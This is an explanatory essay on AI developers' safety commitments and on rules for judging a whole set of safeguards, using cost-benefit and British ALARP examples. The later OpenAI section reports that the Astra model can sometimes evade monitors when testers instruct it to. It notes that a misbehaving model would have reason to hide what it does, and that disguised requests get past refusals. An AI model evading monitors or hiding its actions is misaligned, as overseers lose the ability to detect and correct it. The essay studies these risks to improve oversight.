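In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, graded nine companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping commitments to pause development if their systems came close to specified danger levels.

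Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public information and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. A company that says little about its safeguards therefore tends to get a poor grade, however much it spends on them. Several of the reviewers were already known for their concern about advanced AI, which may have made them strict. Mistral objected that the method penalizes developers who publish their models, since business customers can add the safety controls they need. That is true, but those customers can also decide not to pay for any.

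Within weeks of this criticism, OpenAI began the first of two pauses, so a weaker written commitment didn't mean that the company would never stop. But it does leave outsiders with less to hold the company to when stopping becomes inconvenient.

Some of the strongest criticism has come from the companies' own staff. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, supported his warning but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

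Mills reported in November that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The report relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources, too few to establish how common these views are in companies with thousands of employees. But these sources know about models that outsiders can't examine, so their concern deserves more weight than an outsider's guess.

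In their replies, the companies didn't dispute that the problem is hard. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In August, The Next Web had quoted Anthropic as saying it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic now said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and gave the delayed training as an example. The delay is better evidence than a promise, though Anthropic didn't say how long it lasted or what it cost.

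Anthropic also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Some employees want to reserve future models for internal use. Such a model would still need isolation, monitoring and staff to respond to alerts, but it would bring in no sales revenue to fund these safeguards. Advocates could also no longer argue that the safeguards are required for a release.

Either company could answer its critics better by publishing how long each safety delay lasted, how much computing power it uses for monitoring, and how often its leaders reject a safeguard that their own advisers recommended. The number of rejections would probably be the most informative, because it would show what happens when safety conflicts with the release schedule. Someone outside the company would still need to check that number, since advisers who expect a refusal may stop recommending safeguards, which would lower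 the count.

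## Rules for deciding on a whole set of safeguards

Leaders who approve or reject safeguards one at a time can choose the wrong set even if every calculation is right. They can avoid this by deciding on the whole set at once. There are several rules for doing this, and a set that passes under one can fail under another, so leaders should choose a rule before they look at the figures.

### Comparing packages

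The most direct rule is to list every feasible combination of safeguards with its yearly cost and remaining expected loss, then choose the one with the lowest sum of the two. The table shows the larger combinations of A, B and C, the three safeguards against a $100 million loss. The last column applies if C misses everything B misses.

| Package | Yearly cost ($m) | Remaining loss if failures are independent ($m) | Remaining loss if B and C overlap ($m) |
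|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20 | 2.4 | 6 |
| A and B | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| B and C | 10 | 12 | 30 |

If failures are independent, every pair costs $22 million in total and the full set costs $22.4 million. If B and C overlap, either pair that includes A still costs $22 million, but B and C together cost $40 million. A committee that suspects an overlap between B and C but can't measure it should therefore pick a pair that includes A.

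HSE, the British safety regulator, has a similar rule for dangerous industrial sites. Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, inspectors compare every option, or combination of options, with the same baseline. Here the baseline is the $100 million loss with no safeguards. A fixed baseline prevents an advocate from making one safeguard look best by choosing the order of purchase.

Ranking safeguards by return per dollar, the usual alternative, overvalues those that overlap, but a committee can correct for this by recalculating the returns after each purchase. The correction works fairly well for safeguards on a single path. If they all cost the same, buying the one that adds the most savings at each step achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible savings for that number of purchases. This follows from a theorem that George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher published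 in 1978.

Recalculating after each purchase doesn't help with complements. Suppose an organization faces losses of $100 million and has $10 million to spend. Safeguard C costs $4 million and stops 60 percent of losses. An alert system costs $3 million and an on-call team $5 million. Neither prevents any loss alone, but together they stop 90 percent. Judged individually, only C has a positive return, so the committee buys it. The committee then recalculates, finds that neither remaining item would add anything by itself, and stops with a remaining loss of $40 million. The alert system and the team would have cost $8 million and left a loss of $10 million.

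Comparing packages avoids this mistake only if the right package is on the list. Ten safeguards make more than a thousand combinations, so the CISO will shortlist a few and could leave out an inconvenient one. The committee can limit this risk by requiring the list to include the present package, the present package with each safeguard removed in turn, and the cheapest package the CISO is willing to run. Choosing the lowest average total also ignores how large the losses could be in a bad year.

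### Limiting the loss that remains

A committee can instead set the largest expected loss it will accept and buy the cheapest package that stays within that limit. With a limit of $3 million, no pair of safeguards passes, but all three together do, with an expected loss of $2.4 million. Meeting the limit costs the organization $0.4 million a year more than choosing the best pair. If B and C overlap, even the full set leaves an expected loss of $6 million, so no package passes. The organization must then find another safeguard, restrict what the AI system can do, or not run it.

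Numerical risk limits are common in some industries. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) cites suggested upper limits for one person's yearly risk of death, which are 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The limit is looser for workers because they benefit directly from the activity. Each limit applies to the combined risk from all the hazards a person faces from the site, and a decision about a single item rarely changes that total much. An AI budget committee should likewise apply its limit to the whole stack of safeguards. It also has to count its systems, because a company that runs ten assistants with a $3 million limit on each has accepted up to $30 million in total.

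According to Oil & Gas UK, the gap between the estimated risk and the limit must be clearly larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. The full set of A, B and C would probably fail this test. If each miss rate were 8 percent higher than measured, so that A missed 21.6 percent of cases instead of 20, the remaining loss would be $3.02 million.

A narrow gap also makes testing expensive. Suppose every missed case costs the same, so the $3 million limit corresponds to a joint miss rate of 3 percent. If the true rate is 2.4 percent, a tester would need roughly 4,700 planted cases for an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the stack is within the limit. If the true rate were 1 percent, about 350 cases would be enough. Cheaper testing would therefore offset part of the cost of a better safeguard.

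A limit doesn't account for the price of safeguards. It gives a company just under it no reason to buy a cheap safeguard that would halve the remaining loss, and it may require a company just over it to pay far more than the last improvement is worth.

### The British rule of gross disproportion

British safety law deals with the first of these problems by requiring companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a company weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and must adopt a safety measure unless these would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company may therefore have to adopt a measure that costs more than it saves.

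HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. The second judgement depends on the probability of the explosion, which HSE doesn't give. HSE's guidance values preventing a death at about £1 million. If the explosion had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, preventing it would be worth £1.5 million. At 1 in 100,000, preventing it would be worth £1,500, and the measure would cost almost 700 times its benefit.

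UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' copy of an HSE draft, states the test as a formula. A company may reject a measure if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor.

HSE has never set a fixed value for the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones, according to HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis.

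The British rule covers only harm to people, so suppose the $100 million in the running example is the value of injuries. With A, B and C in place, an engineer proposes a fourth safeguard that costs $3 million a year and would stop half of what gets past them. It would prevent $1.2 million of harm, so its cost is 2.5 times its benefit. It fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British rule, the company must buy it if the factor is 3 and may refuse if the factor is 2. If B and C overlap, the fourth safeguard prevents $3 million of harm, and the company must buy it under either factor. If the fourth safeguard misses the same cases as the other three, it prevents nothing and the company may refuse.

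The rule also keeps safeguards that a committee would cut if it judged each one separately. A, B and C each cost between 1.04 and 1.11 times what they save when the other two are in place. HSE tells inspectors that even a ratio of 2 may not differ significantly from 1 once they allow for uncertainty, so the company would have to keep all three. Oil & Gas UK warns against a related trick, "reverse ALARP", in which a company lets an existing safeguard lapse and then argues that restoring it would cost too much.

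The order in which a company buys safeguards can still distort the result. Oil & Gas UK describes a cheap option and a more effective, expensive one. The expensive option would be compulsory on its own, but may not be once the company has installed the cheap one. Suppose the yearly harm is $10 million and the factor is 3. The cheap option costs $1 million and prevents half the harm, and the expensive one costs $18 million and prevents 90 percent. On its own, the expensive option costs twice its benefit, so the company must buy it. After the cheap option is installed, the expensive one would prevent only another $4.5 million of harm, if the two fail independently. It would then cost four times its benefit, and the company could refuse to buy it. The people at risk would be left with $5 million of harm a year, instead of $1 million with the expensive option alone.

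HSE's common baseline closes this loophole, because the company has to judge both options against the original $10 million. But it creates another, because the two options together cost $19 million and prevent $9.5 million, so the package passes at a ratio of 2 even though $18 million of the cost buys only $4.5 million of extra protection. A committee needs to see the ratios for both the package and the last item added.

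The rule's biggest weakness is the quality of the estimates. HSE accepts that the estimated frequency of an accident may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, which is much larger than the difference between a factor of 2 and a factor of 3. HSE therefore doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument, and expects companies to show how the result changes with different inputs. It also requires established good practice as a minimum, so most companies never need the calculation. AI developers have much less good practice to follow, so they have to rely on the calculation even though their estimates are less reliable than those of other industries.

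Leaving so much to judgement has drawbacks. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* says that uncertainty about how to apply the rule can add expense and delay in the nuclear industry. HSE reminds its staff that the rule doesn't entitle them to demand every conceivable barrier.

### Minimum standards and outside conditions

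A decision maker can avoid estimating losses by buying whatever a government, customer or insurer requires. Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the UK government, is a typical minimum standard. It covers five controls: firewalls, secure settings, security updates, control of user access, and protection against malware. At the basic level a company answers a questionnaire about itself, and at the higher level an assessor tests its systems. The retailer could use it to show that its computers meet a sensible minimum, but the five controls don't include checking what an AI assistant writes or having a team watch for abuse.

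Insurers' questionnaires, like the one Marsh McLennan used in its study, also tend to list controls one by one. An insurer pays if the controls don't work together, but it can rarely tell from a form whether they do.

Rules for AI developers are less specific about which safeguards to use but stricter about the reasoning behind them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses both. It commits the company to assessing the risk that remains after its safeguards are applied and to documenting why that risk is acceptable. This assessment covers the whole set of safeguards,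 but a developer can still base it on the assumption that they fail independently.

In the United States, the main federal commitments are voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

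The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum standards for oversight are due by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The hiring deadline therefore falls a month before the standards are due. If the companies write the standards after seeing the auditors' early findings, they could set the minimum at whatever they already do.

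| Condition | What it covers | Evidence about safeguards in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Five separate controls | None |
| Insurers' questionnaires | Mostly separate controls | Little |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework and incident reports | Indirect: how the developer judges whether its safeguards are adequate |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk assessment and a decision to accept the remaining risk | Indirect: why the remaining risk is acceptable |
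| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Depends on the standards due on 31 January |

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord as four layers of oversight. Like any others, these layers can fail together. If the internal auditors, the external auditors and the board all rely on the same monitoring reports, all three will miss any error in them. The article also reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding, which would make the minimum harder for a company to ignore but no more informative.

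### How OpenAI words its limits

OpenAI's two frameworks define danger precisely but leave open how much of it to accept. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. The Frontier Governance Framework uses a lower threshold for harm, an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

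These figures determine which harms count, but they don't limit how likely such a harm may be. On likelihood, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its newer document refers to "acceptable levels" with "appropriate safety margins". A 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $1 billion incident means an expected loss of $10 million a year, and a 1 in 100,000 chance means $10,000. OpenAI's wording doesn't settle whether either is acceptable, so its leaders have to decide.

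OpenAI plans to set a threshold, numerical or otherwise, for how well each safeguard has to work. These thresholds can't replace one for the whole set. If three safeguards may each miss up to 10 percent of cases, and all three just pass, the joint miss rate is 0.1 percent if they fail independently and 10 percent if they miss the same cases.

The 2025 version also dropped an older test of the safeguards together, in which staff repeated the tests of dangerous ability on the model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI called that approach flawed and preferred to assess each safeguard thoroughly. It was probably right about the flaw, because a model that refuses plainly worded test questions may still help someone who disguises the request. It would have been better to test each safeguard and also have skilled attackers test them all together.

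OpenAI applied the wording to its Astra model. In 2025 the company had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its framework called for a halt to further development until it had. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged that the new safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It released the model two days later.

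The limit led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, hold back a large training run until 28 August, and strengthen several layers. But the company decided what was sufficient within four weeks, when it already had a finished model. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have set the same standard a year earlier.

The published results are also mostly for single layers. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. It never tried to attack off-limits targets in a test where the predecessor, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 percent of runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. The model's good behaviour and the monitoring could therefore fail together, since a misbehaving model would also have a reason to hide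 what it was doing. Separate scores for the two layers can't show how likely that is.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), promises that the company will slow or stop work on systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard" and calls for shared standards on when developers should do so. A shared standard would help most if it included a number, or at least a test that a set of safeguards could clearly fail.

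### Guarding against abuse

Approving a package as a whole makes it easy to hide a weak item in it. Suppose someone adds to A, B and C a fourth product that costs $3 million a year and stops only a tenth of what reaches it. The return on the package falls from 388 to 325 percent, which still looks excellent. A removal test reveals the problem by comparing each product's cost with the losses that removing it would add. A, B and C each cost about 1.2 times the losses they prevent, while the fourth product costs 12.5 times the losses it prevents. The committee should drop the worst item and recalculate before it considers dropping another.

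A team can also wait for the test result and then propose a limit just above it. If the full stack leaves a loss of $6 million, a $7 million limit will seem prudent. The remedy is to set the limit before the test, record the date, and give the record to someone outside the team that wants approval. If the committee learns something new about the danger and has to change the limit, it should give its reasons in writing and apply the new limit to the next test. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

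OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It can do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. These are good conditions for a company to set itself. The first is the hardest to check, because every developer can point to its rivals and argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk.

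It is harder to notice when a retailer meets every requirement but remains unprotected, because nobody has to act in bad faith. The retailer could hold a security certificate, own a filter with a good test score and employ two analysts, while the filter's alerts go to a mailbox that no one reads. A whole-stack test would reveal this problem, which a check of each item would miss, because the tester plants abusive messages and counts how many reach a customer or go unanswered. The contract with an auditor should therefore specify this test, and the committee should withhold approval until it has the result.

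An approval also needs an end date. HSE requires companies to keep reviewing their risks and the measures available, and treats relaxing a safeguard as exceptional. OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk, and decides at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. The retailer's committee could approve its stack for a year and list the events that would end the approval early, such as a new model behind the filter or a published method of bypassing the filter. That list should also include any proposal to cut a safeguard. If the finance director wants to drop the analysts in March, the committee should repeat the whole-stack test without them before it agrees.
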